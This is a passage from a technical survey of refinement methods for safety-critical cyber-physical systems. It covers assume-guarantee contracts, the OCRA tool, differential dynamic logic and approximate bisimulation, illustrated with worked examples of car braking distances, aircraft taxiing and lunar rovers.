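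The obligation is harder to check than guard strengthening because it concerns possible futures as well as single steps. Li and Smith suggest ways to satisfy it, such as designing actions that can handle more kinds of input, but do not work through a full development. Meeting the obligation preserves only the possibility of reaching a goal, because the environment may still prevent the agent from getting there.

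## Dividing a specification among components

Few carmakers build every part of a driverless car themselves. One firm may supply the perception software, another the planner and a third the brakes, without seeing each other's designs. The carmaker has to split the specification of the whole car into one for each part, so that any parts that meet their specifications will work together. This is a refinement step from an abstract model of the car as a single block to a concrete model of connected parts. The usual tool is the contract, which *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) proposes as a technical complement to the legal contracts between manufacturers and suppliers.

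### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of sets of behaviours. The assumption A describes how the component's surroundings must behave, and the guarantee G describes what the component promises in return. Surroundings E meet the contract if E ⊆ A. A component M implements it if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that G holds in every behaviour of M in which A holds. If the brakes' contract assumes a dry road and guarantees a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the brakes may do anything on ice without breaking it.

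The condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A. Saturating a contract means replacing G with G ∪ ¬A. The same components still implement the contract, but the condition is now just that M is included in the new G, like satisfaction in the first section. The formulas below are for saturated contracts.

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C, written C′ ⪯ C, if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

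A part that meets the refined contract C′ must work wherever a part that meets C would have worked, so refinement may only strengthen the guarantee and weaken the assumption. The rest of the car relies on the guarantee, so the new part must deliver at least as much. The rest of the car also has to make the assumption true, so the new part may not require more. For example, brakes that guarantee a deceleration of 5 m/s² on dry and wet roads can replace brakes that guarantee 4 m/s² on dry roads. Brakes that guarantee 5 m/s² only with new tyres cannot replace them, because the original contract does not assume new tyres.

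Contracts remove one of the oddities from the first section, where a model that kept only the behaviours on dry roads counted as a refinement. A contract puts the weather in the assumption, and removing wet roads from that assumption does not count as a refinement.

### A budget of 65 metres

Suppose the car drives at no more than 20 m/s, which a separate speed limiter enforces, and must stop within 65 m of an obstacle's appearance. The carmaker divides this specification among three suppliers:

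| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car | The speed is at most 20 m/s and the road is dry | The car stops within 65 m of an obstacle's appearance |
| Perception | None | It reports an obstacle within 0.3 s and keeps reporting it until the car stands |
| Planner | A reported obstacle stays reported until the car stands | It requests full braking within 0.2 s of the report and keeps the request on until the car stands |
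| Brakes | The request stays on until the car stands, and the road is dry | They slow the car by at least 4 m/s² from 0.15 s after the request until it stands |

The three delays add up to 0.65 s, in which the car travels at most 13 m. Braking then takes at most 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m. The total is 63 m, so the split is sound, with 2 m to spare.

Suppose the perception supplier can promise a report only within 0.45 s. The delays grow to 0.8 s, during which the car travels 16 m. The total stopping distance becomes 66 m, and the refinement check fails. The car could hit the obstacle even if every supplier met its contract. The carmaker learns this before anyone writes software or machines brake discs.

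Brakes that guarantee a deceleration of 4.1 m/s² would repair the split, since the car would then need about 64.8 m to stop. A speed limit of 19.8 m/s would also bring the stopping distance below 65 m, but it would strengthen the whole car's assumption. The new contract would then not refine the original, so whoever ordered a car for 20 m/s would have to agree to the change.

Behind this arithmetic is an operation called composition, which gives the contract of two connected parts:

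C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂ )

Both guarantees hold, so the new guarantee is their intersection. The new assumption is the largest set A for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂. The surroundings must supply whatever each part needs that the other does not provide. When we compose the planner with the brakes, "the request stays on" is no longer part of the assumption because the planner guarantees it, while "the road is dry" remains. The definition extends to any number of parts. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies if each component meets its own.

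Benveniste and his co-authors also list the property that lets suppliers work independently. If C₁ and C₂ are compatible, and C₁′ refines C₁ and C₂′ refines C₂, then C₁′ ⊗ C₂′ refines C₁ ⊗ C₂. Each supplier can therefore refine its own contract, and subcontract parts of it, without consulting the others.

We can also work the budget backwards. If the planner and the brakes are fixed, how slow may perception be? Braking uses 50 m of the 65, which leaves 15 m, or 0.75 s. The planner and the brakes use 0.35 s of that, so perception has 0.4 s, and the carmaker was asking for more than it needed when it demanded 0.3 s. The general form of this calculation is the quotient, which gives the weakest contract for a missing part. For a system contract C = (A, G) and an existing part with contract C₂, it is

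C / C₂ = ( A ∩ G₂, (G ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₂) ).

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing part's assumption. The slide set by Benveniste's group still lists the quotient as nonexistent for contracts of this kind, but Incer Romeo and others published the formula for it in 2018.

A quotient can be correct and still specify a part that nobody can build. *Correct-by-construction* (Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats realizability, a supplier's ability to build a device that meets the contract, as a separate condition. For example, a supplier whose best time is 0.45 s cannot accept a contract for 0.4 s, even if the specification was divided correctly.

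### The obligations that OCRA generates

Real contracts contain temporal formulas, and few decompositions reduce to a sum. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, in *OCRA*, present a tool that turns the check into proof obligations. An engineer describes the tree of components, their contracts and the wiring between them. For a component with contract (A, G) whose n parts have one contract each, and with γ for the wiring, OCRA generates n + 1 obligations:

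- The parts deliver the guarantee: (¬A₁ ∨ G₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬Aₙ ∨ Gₙ) ∧ γ ⇒ (¬A ∨ G).
- For each part i, the other parts and the surroundings make its assumption true: A ∧ γ ∧ (¬Aⱼ ∨ Gⱼ for every j ≠ i) ⇒ Aᵢ.

The stopping example has four such obligations. The one about the guarantee amounts to 63 ≤ 65. The planner's assumption follows from perception's guarantee, and the brakes' assumption follows from the planner's guarantee and the dry road. Perception has no assumptions, so its obligation holds trivially.

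Many earlier methods treated a contract as a mere implication and imposed no obligations about assumptions. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, show what such methods can miss. Their example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within 10 time units of a change at the pedals, provided that the two pedal signals always agree and at most one fault occurs. The braking computer and the hydraulics each get 5 units. This division meets the limit only if the computer's output stays valid, which a further contract guarantees. The computer contains two redundant control units and a switch that falls back on the second unit when the first fails.

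In an earlier formalisation by another team, one of the switch's contracts assumed that its selection signal stayed on forever. No other part guaranteed this, and OCRA returned a behaviour in which the signal was off. Moving the condition from the assumption into the guarantee, as "if the signal stays on, the output follows in time", fixed the problem. The same switches implement both versions, so a method based only on implementations cannot distinguish them. OCRA also found a mistake in the wiring. A first draft counted the computer's output as valid only if both control units were valid, so a single fault in the backup unit was enough to break the guarantee. The correct condition required only one of the units to be valid.

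After these repairs, OCRA checked the refinement steps within a few seconds and found no counterexample in any of them. For ordinary temporal logic, OCRA can fully prove that a refinement is correct. However, the brake model mixes discrete steps with continuous time, which makes the problem undecidable, and OCRA searched only for counterexamples up to a bound of 10, so a longer one could still exist.

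### Taxiing from the gate to the runway

*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) uses contracts to specify an aircraft that taxis by itself from the gate to the runway. A route generator picks a path through the airport map, a trajectory generator turns it into a series of motions, and a trajectory follower steers the aircraft along them.

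The system is described in two views, one of which, the protocol view, covers the order of events. In this view, the route generator assumes that the lower layers eventually report each route as finished. It guarantees that it will issue a route after each takeoff command and report completion after the route is done. The lower layers assume nothing and guarantee that they will finish every route. Together these contracts imply that every command is eventually completed, and OCRA can check the refinement.

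The functional view covers the data. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the taxiway's centreline, a requirement the team wrote in first-order logic for an automatic solver. Like our 65 m, this distance is a budget, with separate allowances for errors in the estimate of the aircraft's position, the steering and the simplified model of the aircraft. The team had to give the solver an axiom stating that these errors add up.

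The number of motions depends on the route. The aircraft must stop at every "hold short" line, so a route with n lines has n + 1 segments, and a fixed set of contracts covers only one value of n. The team therefore used induction, checking the refinement for n = 0 and then showing that adding a segment preserves it. They know of no general method for missions in which a system uses its capabilities an unknown number of times.

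They set out to find such gaps and list six. Writing the models was slow even for this simplified system. Errors were hard to fix because solvers returned results in terms that no longer related to the original requirements. A camera that uses a neural network to measure the distance to the centreline meets its contract only with some probability, and *ScenicProver* (2025) provides probabilistic contracts for this case. New requirements could also force changes at every level. If the aircraft must avoid unexpected obstacles, it may have to stop halfway along a trajectory, and a signal that means only "finished" is no longer enough.

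The most important gap for the proof is between the two views. The team checked each view with a different tool and never formally combined them, relying on having built the models to fit together.

### Contracts written in different languages

*Contract-Based Hierarchical Modeling and Traceability of Heterogeneous Requirements* (Naik, Pinto and Nuzzo, 2024) arranges requirements in networks of contracts, with one layer for each level of detail. Within a layer, composition joins the contracts of different components, and conjunction joins several contracts for the same component. Between layers, the lower contracts must refine the upper ones, even if the upper layer describes discrete steps and the lower one continuous motion.

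Comparing them requires a translation, and a careless one gives wrong answers. Suppose we translate real numbers into whole numbers by rounding up. Then 2.8 and 2.5 both become 3, and the true statement 3 ≤ 3 would suggest that 2.8 ≤ 2.5. Naik and his co-authors avoid this with two translations, αₗ, which can lose behaviours, and αᵤ, which can add them. They translate a lower-level contract (A, G) as

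(αₗ(A), αᵤ(G)).

Shrinking the assumption and enlarging the guarantee both make refinement harder to establish, so a check that succeeds at the upper level also holds at the lower level. Translating the upper contract downwards with a matching pair of functions provably always gives the same result.

The case study is a planned mission in which three lunar rovers drive 5 m in a straight line, with two following the leader at distances of 4 m and 6 m. At the mission level, each rover must always drive in the right direction, eventually reach its destination and stop there. The system-level requirements cover speed, acceleration, sideways drift and spacing over 2,400 seconds of continuous time, which the translation divides into 1,000 steps of 2.4 seconds.

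A simulated drive met every system-level requirement, but all three rovers rolled backwards between 115 and 230 seconds. This violated the mission-level requirement on direction for dozens of steps, which was enough to refute the refinement. The system-level requirements capped the rovers' speed at 10 cm/s but set no lower limit, which allowed negative speeds. Proving the refinement after a repair would take another method, since no number of simulations covers every possible drive.

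### Computing a contract for the missing part

OCRA and similar tools check contracts that engineers have already written. Two papers from October 2026 compute them instead.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) shows how to calculate compositions and quotients for contracts that combine starting conditions, invariants and requirements that something happen infinitely often. The difficult step is eliminating from the formulas every signal that is not at the new part's boundary. In the paper's example, automatic emergency braking, a supervisor sends speed commands, and the vehicle's actual speed one second later is within 0.5 m/s of the command. With an obstacle d metres ahead, the vehicle must cover at most d − 1 metres in the next second, so the command must be at most d − 1.5. Commands cannot be negative, so this is possible only if the obstacle is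 at least 1.5 m away, which the target contract assumes.

The exact result of eliminating variables may not fit the procedure's form of contract. The procedure then returns a contract that does fit and is still sound, although it may demand more than necessary. Running time rises steeply with the number of variables eliminated. On one family of test problems with Boolean variables, eliminating two took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds and eight took more than 600 seconds.

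*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) uses the quotient to write the task for a language model. In the case study, the model must produce the controller for a simulated warehouse robot that drives to a dock and keeps at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Perception, localisation and the drive are fixed, and each works as specified only while the robot turns slowly enough. Perception, for instance, needs slow turns so that the camera image and the laser scan line up.

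A task description that covers only the mission leaves these limits out. A controller can then follow its instructions but turn too fast, make the position reports unreliable and drive too close to the worker. The quotient includes the limits automatically because it requires the missing component to satisfy its neighbours' assumptions.

Damera and his co-authors also prove that tests with idealised stand-ins for the neighbours cannot reveal this kind of failure. An ideal stand-in reports exact positions however fast the robot turns. Some faulty controllers behave identically to a correct one in all such tests, so running more tests does not help. Once the requirement includes the limit on turning, a test can check the controller's commands against that limit with no neighbours present.

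A quotient may be impossible to implement even if some behaviour satisfies it. One of the limits applies to the turning rate during the two seconds before a stop, and a controller does not always know two seconds ahead that it will stop. A controller that never turns faster than 0.8 radians per second meets all the limits without needing to know this. The team wrote a reference controller that met the full requirement in 30 simulated runs. By their formula, 30 runs without a failure give 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 9.5%. The runs therefore show that the requirement is achievable, but they are weak evidence that the controller is safe.

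### Empty promises and missing assumptions

Every component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. OCRA's obligations prevent this inside a system by requiring some other part to make each assumption true, but they don't check the assumption of the top-level contract. If the contract for the whole car assumes that no obstacle ever appears at short range, all the proofs may succeed without guaranteeing anything about how the car behaves when one does. The satisfaction argument must therefore address whether a top-level assumption such as "the road is dry" is acceptable.

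Combining components can also make an assumption nearly impossible to meet. Suppose the planner sends its braking request as a 0.1-second pulse, while the brakes assume that a request stays on until the car stops. Each contract is reasonable on its own, but together they work only where no obstacle ever appears in front of a moving car. A check that some behaviour satisfies the combined contract would still pass, because driving on an empty road satisfies it. Engineers should therefore also check that the contract allows a behaviour in which an obstacle appears and the car stops.

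Saturation creates a less obvious loophole. Suppose the brakes fail on a dry road and it rains an hour later. If the contract assumes that the road is always dry, the assumption is false for the journey as a whole, so the journey lies in ¬A and the failed brakes have still met their contract. When Damera's team assign blame for failures in their robot study, they close this loophole by counting a failed guarantee against a component if its assumption had held up to and including the moment of failure, whatever happened later.

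Shared resources cause trouble because contracts often omit them. Suppose the perception supplier measured its 0.3 seconds on an otherwise idle processor, and the carmaker puts a map-updating task on the same processor. If that task runs first and takes 0.15 seconds, the report arrives after 0.45 seconds and the car needs 66 m. The written contracts still add up to 63 m, and the refinement check succeeds because it covers only the assumptions that engineers thought to write down. To expose the problem, the engineers have to treat the processor's scheduler as a component. Perception then assumes a certain amount of processor time within each period, and the scheduler has to guarantee it. If the map task makes that guarantee impossible, the obligation about perception's assumption fails. The same applies to data buses, power supplies and anything else that two parts share.

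### Circular arguments

The parts of a system often depend on one another. In the warehouse, perception is accurate if the controller turns the robot slowly, and we might design a controller that turns slowly if its position reports are accurate. Let P mean "the reports are always accurate" and Q mean "the robot always turns slowly". Perception has the contract (Q, P) and the controller has (P, Q). Together, these contracts do not imply that P and Q hold. A behaviour in which both are false satisfies both contracts, because each contract's assumption is false.

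This argument fails OCRA's proof obligations. To show that perception's assumption holds, we would have to derive Q from the controller's contract, ¬P ∨ Q, which is impossible without P. The composition formula leaves the same gap, because the composed contract assumes P ∪ Q and the environment would therefore have to ensure that at least one of P and Q holds.

For safety properties, we can resolve the circularity by reading the contracts step by step. Suppose both conditions hold at the start, and each contract requires a part to keep its guarantee at every step as long as its assumption has held at all earlier steps. If either condition ever fails, there is a first step at which this happens. Both conditions held before that step, so a part whose guarantee fails there has broken its contract. Therefore, both conditions hold at every step if both parts meet their contracts.

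The argument requires a delay somewhere in the loop. If the accuracy of a report and the turning rate each depended on the other at the same instant, both could fail together without either component violating its contract. A delay in one of the two dependencies is enough to prevent this. A Moore machine is a component whose output depends only on its current state, so a new input can affect only later outputs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops an algebra of safety contracts for such machines. Engineers can also write the step-by-step reading into the guarantee, as "the reports stay accurate unless the robot has already turned too fast". If both contracts take this form and have no separate assumptions, OCRA's obligations hold.

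The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose two driverless cars meet at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each has a contract that assumes the other car eventually crosses and guarantees that it will eventually cross itself. If both wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold. At every moment each car might still cross later, so no step is the first at which something goes wrong. The induction that worked for safety depends on such a step and therefore does not apply.

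The simplest way to avoid circularity is to have one component meet its guarantee without relying on the other. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the most basic rule for two components is non-circular in this way and has proved quite useful even for safety. Likewise, the taxiing aircraft's route generator relies on the lower layers to finish, and they rely on nothing. In the emergency-braking example, the vehicle assumes that the supervisor commands motion infinitely often. The supervisor guarantees this if the traffic ahead clears infinitely often, whether or not the vehicle makes progress.

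Some designs need components that depend on one another. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces the proof rules for such designs from Amir Pnueli's induction over a quantity that cannot decrease for ever to Kenneth McMillan's rule for circular reasoning about liveness. Its method constructs contracts whose liveness goals depend on one another without forming a circle.

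Deadlines can also break the deadlock at the bridge, because they turn the guarantees into safety properties. Suppose the first car must cross within 10 seconds, assuming the second crosses within 15, and the second must cross within 15 seconds, assuming the first crosses within 10. The first car's assumption cannot fail before its own deadline, so it must cross within 10 seconds, and the second car must then cross within 15. If the deadlines were equal, both cars could miss them at the same moment, and the outcome would depend on whether the contracts excuse simultaneous failures.

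## Refining continuous motion and sampled control

The Event-B model of the pull-over manoeuvre records the car's position only at the end of each control cycle. This is enough to show that the car never passes its target, because a car that never reverses is farthest along when the cycle ends. But the gap between two cars can be smallest partway through a cycle, so a model that checks only for a positive gap at the end can miss a collision. Suppose the cycle lasts half a second, the front car drives at a steady 15 m/s, and the rear car is 10 cm behind it at 16 m/s, braking at 4 m/s². At the end of the cycle, the rear car has slowed to 14 m/s and the calculated gap is 10 cm again. However, after a quarter of a second the rear car would have closed in by 12.5 cm, so the cars would already have collided.

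Shorter cycles reduce this error but don't remove it, and real controllers don't run at perfectly regular intervals. The alternative is to include continuous motion in the model. A model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion is called a hybrid system, and André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, published in 2008, is used to prove properties of such systems.

### Hybrid programs

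The logic describes a system as a hybrid program, built from a few constructs:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Gives x the value of e |
| x := * | Gives x any real value |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f & Q | Lets x change at the rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α; β | Runs α and then β |
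| α* | Repeats α any finite number of times, possibly zero |

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. [α]φ also covers the states during continuous motion, because a run of a differential equation may stop at any time, so every moment of a long motion is the end of a shorter one.

Proofs about a car's motion often don't need a formula for its path. When the car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed v changes at the rate v′ = −4 and the remaining distance d at the rate d′ = −v. The quantity v² − 8d changes at the rate 2v·(−4) − 8·(−v) = 0, so it stays constant. If v² ≤ 8d holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. This argument appears in words in the first section, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check it using a proof rule.

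### A one-line controller

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller can set the velocity v directly, with immediate effect. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. The whole system is

(v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)*

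The controller picks any velocity v for which p + Tv > 0. Then the car moves while the clock t counts up to at most T, and the loop starts again. The claim is that if T > 0 and p > 0 at the start, p > 0 holds after every run.

To prove this, we take p > 0 as the invariant and show that one pass through the loop preserves it. After t seconds the car is at p + vt. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p, so it is positive. If v is negative, p + vt is smallest at the maximum time T, and the test has ensured that p + Tv > 0. So p stays positive throughout the pass, and by induction through any number of passes. The proof holds for journeys of any length, and the time between control decisions can vary up to T.

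With p = 3 m and T = 0.5 s, the controller may choose any velocity above −6 m/s. A program like this, which permits any control action that keeps the system safe, is called a control envelope. Engineers can verify the envelope once for all controllers that stay inside it, and can also derive runtime monitors from it.

A test that rejected every velocity would pass the safety proof, as would an Event-B guard of "false". In this envelope at least one velocity is always available, because v = 0 passes the test whenever p is positive.

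### Comparing two hybrid programs

Differential dynamic logic on its own can prove that a program is safe, but not that one program implements another. *Differential Refinement Logic* (Loos and Platzer, 2016) adds the formula α ≤ β for this purpose. The formula is true in a given state if, from that state, β can reach every state that α can. The concrete program is on the left, as in C ⊑ A.

The main rules break a comparison of two programs into comparisons of their parts:

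- ?φ ≤ ?ψ holds exactly when φ implies ψ. This is Event-B's guard strengthening.
- (x := e) ≤ (x := *) always holds.
- α₁; β₁ ≤ α₂; β₂ holds if α₁ ≤ α₂ and [α₁](β₁ ≤ β₂).
- α* ≤ β* holds if [α*](α ≤ β).

The box in the last two rules means that the second half of a program has to refine its counterpart only in states that the first half can produce, and a loop body only in states that the loop can reach.

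Suppose a concrete controller for the simple car always sets v := −p/(2T), which takes the car at most halfway to zero before the next decision. Then p + Tv = p/2, so the choice lies inside the envelope when p is positive but not when p is negative. The loop rule therefore requires us to show that p stays positive in the concrete system. We can reuse the envelope's safety proof for this, because it shows that one pass of the envelope preserves p > 0, and while p > 0 holds, a pass of the concrete system is also a pass of the envelope.

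Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, show how much of such a comparison can be automated. For two systems that each repeat a controller followed by a motion, the usual proof shows that the concrete controller refines the abstract one, and that the concrete motion refines the abstract one after the concrete controller has run. If the controllers are discrete and contain no loops, comparing them is always decidable. Comparing the motions may be harder, but it always reduces to an ordinary formula of differential dynamic logic. Adding the core of the calculus to KeYmaera X took about four hours and 300 lines of code.

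The formula α ≤ β compares reachable states, so it can hold even when the programs' timing differs. Loos and Platzer give the example of x′ = 2 and x′ = 9. Both can take x to any value at or above its starting point, so each refines the other, although one is more than four times as fast. Adding a clock to both programs removes the equivalence, so engineers who want to preserve a deadline must include one. In Prebet and Platzer's 2024 version, the rate x′ is part of the state, so the two programs differ even without a clock.

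*A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (Hellwig, Qian and Platzer, 2026) compares whole motions instead of end states. In its logic, α refines β with respect to chosen variables if β can reproduce the complete course of those variables in α, over the same length of time. The logic also covers equations that constrain a motion without directly giving its rate of change, which are common in models of mechanical linkages and electrical circuits. Before analysing such equations, engineers usually transform them to expose hidden constraints, and the calculus can certify each transformation.

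### Why reaching a goal does not carry over

Two rules connect refinement with the properties of programs. If α ≤ β, then

- [β]φ implies [α]φ
- ⟨α⟩φ implies ⟨β⟩φ

So a safety proof carries over from the abstract program to the concrete one, but a proof that some run reaches a goal carries over only from the concrete program to the abstract one. In the envelope for the simple car, for example, some run from p = 8 reaches p = 100, because the controller is allowed to drive away from zero. The concrete controller that always covers half the remaining distance towards zero refines the envelope, but none of its runs from p = 8 exceeds 8.

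A proof of ⟨β⟩φ thus shows only that the abstract model can reach the goal. It does not show what the concrete controller will do. Even a direct proof of ⟨α⟩φ for the concrete system may be weak, because it requires only one run that reaches the goal. If the model contains other drivers, that can be a run in which they all make room for the car. To show that the car arrives whatever they do, engineers need a progress argument, for instance with a variant.

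Refinement does not preserve the availability of a safe choice either. This property corresponds to the formula ⟨ctrl⟩true, which means that the controller ctrl has at least one run, so engineers must prove it again for the concrete controller, as they must with deadlock freedom in Event-B.

The second rule is still useful for finding errors. If the concrete system can reach a crash, so can the abstract one, so the abstract model's safety proof must contain a mistake or rest on an assumption that the concrete model breaks.

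### From continuous sensing to sampling

The car in the first section had to brake once the remaining distance fell to v²/(2b), and its modeled controller reacted at that exact moment. Loos and Platzer call such a controller event-triggered. It is comparatively easy to verify, but nobody can build it because it would have to sense the car's position continuously. A time-triggered controller can be built because it reads its sensors at intervals, but it must choose an action that stays safe until the next reading, and this delay makes the safety proof harder. With refinement, engineers can prove the event-triggered model safe and then show that the time-triggered one refines it.

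Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, work through this step for a car that must stop before a mark at position m. The car can accelerate at A or brake at B, and the two models are:

```
event = ((brake ∪ ?x < θ; acc); (plant & x ≤ θ ∪ plant & x ≥ θ))*
time  = ((brake ∪ ?x < θ_T; acc); t := 0; plant, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)*
```

The plant is the car's motion, given by x′ = v and v′ = a. The threshold θ = m − v²/(2B) is the last position from which the car can stop by m when braking at rate B. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only before θ.

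In the event-triggered model, the motion has two alternatives that meet at θ. A car that reaches θ must stop evolving there so that the controller can act, and it can then continue on the other side. Without the second alternative, no car could cross θ in the model, whatever its controller did. A controller that kept accelerating would seem safe only because the model did not allow motion past θ.

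The threshold must depend on speed. Loos and Platzer consider a controller that brakes 10 feet before a stop sign. The car passes that point while still braking, so "at least 10 feet away" is not an invariant. A fast car also could not stop in that distance. The condition "at least v²/(2B) away" is an invariant, as the first section showed.

The threshold θ_T for the time-triggered model allows for full acceleration until the next reading, just as the full RSS formula does for the response time. With T as the response time, the distance needed is

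vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The last term is the extra distance needed because the controller samples. With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and B = 4 m/s², it is 1.5 × 2.01 ≈ 3.0 m, so the distance needed grows from 50 m to about 53 m. About 2 m of the increase is the distance covered before the next reading. The other metre is the extra distance needed to brake from 20.2 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

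With the old threshold, a sampled car could overrun the mark. At 50.5 m it would still be allowed to accelerate. A tenth of a second later it would be 48.5 m from the mark, travelling at 20.2 m/s. It would need 51 m to stop, so it would cross the mark at about 4.5 m/s. The pull-over controller needed 56.1 m with the same cycle length because it had to allow for two cycles of acceleration.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* gets from the event-triggered model to the time-triggered one in four steps, each of which is a refinement:

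1. Remove the alternative x ≥ θ. This only takes away a choice, so no further proof is needed.
2. Add the clock t, which must not affect anything else in the system.
3. Replace the test x < θ with x < θ_T. The engineers must show that θ_T is at most θ. This holds if A, B and T are positive and the car is not moving backwards.
4. Replace the limit x ≤ θ on the motion with t ≤ T. The engineers must show that the car stays at or before θ for the next T seconds, whichever action the controller has chosen.

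The main proof comes in the fourth step, where the engineers have to show that the controller keeps the car from crossing θ. After step 1, the model only assumed that the car stopped evolving there. If the car brakes, its distance to θ and its braking distance shrink together, so it never crosses. If it accelerates, θ_T leaves enough room.

The time limit T in the final model is an upper bound, so the proof still applies if the controller sometimes runs early. It doesn't apply if a busy processor delays the controller beyond T or if the controller acts on an old reading. The final model therefore needs two domain assumptions that the event-triggered model did not: the controller runs on time, and its readings are current.

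### Which design changes are refinements

Engineers often begin with a simplified model and make it more realistic later. In earlier proofs about robots and cars, they replaced event-triggered control with time-triggered control, removed duplicated code and added sensor uncertainty. After each change they verified every property again, as Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer (2014) describe in *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning*. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* replaces much of this repeated verification with three kinds of refinement.

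A global refinement, such as step 1 above, holds in every state, so KeYmaera X can apply it anywhere in a program. A local refinement, such as steps 3 and 4, holds only under some condition, and the engineers have to show that the condition is true where they make the change. A ghost refinement, such as step 2, adds a variable.

Adding a variable can block a program's runs without causing its safety proof to fail. Suppose we insert "?x = 0; x := 1" into a loop in a program that doesn't otherwise use x. If x starts at zero, the first iteration has no effect on anything else, but the second fails the test and the system can do nothing more. A safety proof would still succeed because blocked runs don't count. Prebet and Platzer's rules allow a new variable only where it leaves the behaviour of the others unchanged. Their proof of step 2 accounted for more than half of all the internal proof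 steps, but KeymaeraX generated most of these automatically.

Their largest example is ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to tell pilots when to climb or descend. An earlier project had proved a model of it safe using a formula that defines a safe instruction in terms of the aircraft's positions at all future times. That formula is easy to understand but slow to evaluate in flight, while a second formula, which divides the possible situations into cases, is quick to evaluate. The two agree only under certain conditions, for instance that some constants are not negative, so the prover could not simply swap one for the other. Transferring the safety proof took over 200 tactics (commands that guide the prover) by hand, but only 16 as a local refinement. These counts cover only the transfer, and someone still had to prove the original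 model safe and the two formulas equivalent.

None of these refinements can justify a change that adds behaviour. Suppose the engineers add a sensor error of up to 2 m to the model and leave the test unchanged. The car may then accelerate at places where the old model required braking, so the new model is not a refinement. If they also move the test's threshold back by 2 m, the new model permits only actions that the old one permitted, so it is a refinement.

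Engineers can also derive a hybrid program from its specification, much as Morgan does for ordinary programs in his textbook. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019) provides laws for doing so. In its thermostat example, one specification assumes that the temperature starts within its limits, and requires that it end within them with the clock at zero. The assignment t := 0 refines this specification. The laws also cover loops and differential equations, and a second example builds a water tank controller.

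### Refinement with a tolerance

Exact refinement is often too strict for physical models. In a simple model, a car may follow its planned path, while the real car drifts a few centimetres to either side or falls slightly behind. Approximate simulation allows such differences. Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed the theory for continuous systems in a 2007 paper.

The definition adapts forward simulation. A relation between concrete and abstract states is an approximate simulation with tolerance ε if it meets three conditions. The observed outputs of related states must differ by at most ε. Every initial concrete state must be related to an initial abstract state. From any pair of related states, the abstract system must be able to match every concrete motion with one of equal duration, so that the two motions end in related states. An approximate bisimulation also requires that the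 concrete system can match every abstract motion in the same way. When ε = 0, these are exact simulation and exact bisimulation.

Suppose an abstract car at position a follows a planned speed w. The concrete car, at position s, tries to follow it with the speed

s′ = w + 0.2(a − s) + δ,

where δ is a disturbance of at most 0.1 m/s in either direction. The middle term is a correction that speeds the car up when it is behind and slows it down when it is ahead. The error e = s − a then changes at the rate −0.2e + δ. When the car is 0.5 m ahead, the correction is −0.1 m/s, which is enough to cancel the largest disturbance. The same holds when it is 0.5 m behind. So if the two cars start together, they never get more than 0.5 m apart, and "within 0.5 m of each other" is an approximate bisimulation. Without the correction, the error could grow by 0.1 m every second, reaching 6 m after a minute,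 and no fixed tolerance would be large enough.

The tolerance uses up part of the safety margin. To show that the real car never passes the mark, the engineers must prove that the abstract car always stays at least 0.5 m short of it. Tolerances add up across a chain of models, so steps with tolerances of 0.5 m and 0.3 m require a margin of 0.8 m. The margin must also cover tolerances in speed. If the real car may be 0.2 m/s faster than the model, its braking distance from about 20 m/s is a metre longer.

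Unlike an ordinary refinement, a bisimulation also preserves the ability to reach a goal. If the simple model has a path that ends at the target, the real car has one that ends within 0.5 m of it. In the example, the correction keeps the real car near whatever path the planner selects, so engineers can plan with a simple model even though the car's actual motion is more complicated, as long as the target is more than 0.5 m wide on each side.

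### A completeness result for robust reachability

Reachability in hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no program can decide every case. Part of the difficulty comes from demanding more precision than any physical system has. For example, "the car stops exactly at the target" may be true of a model but become false after the slightest disturbance, while "the car stops within 10 cm of the target" remains true under any small enough disturbance.

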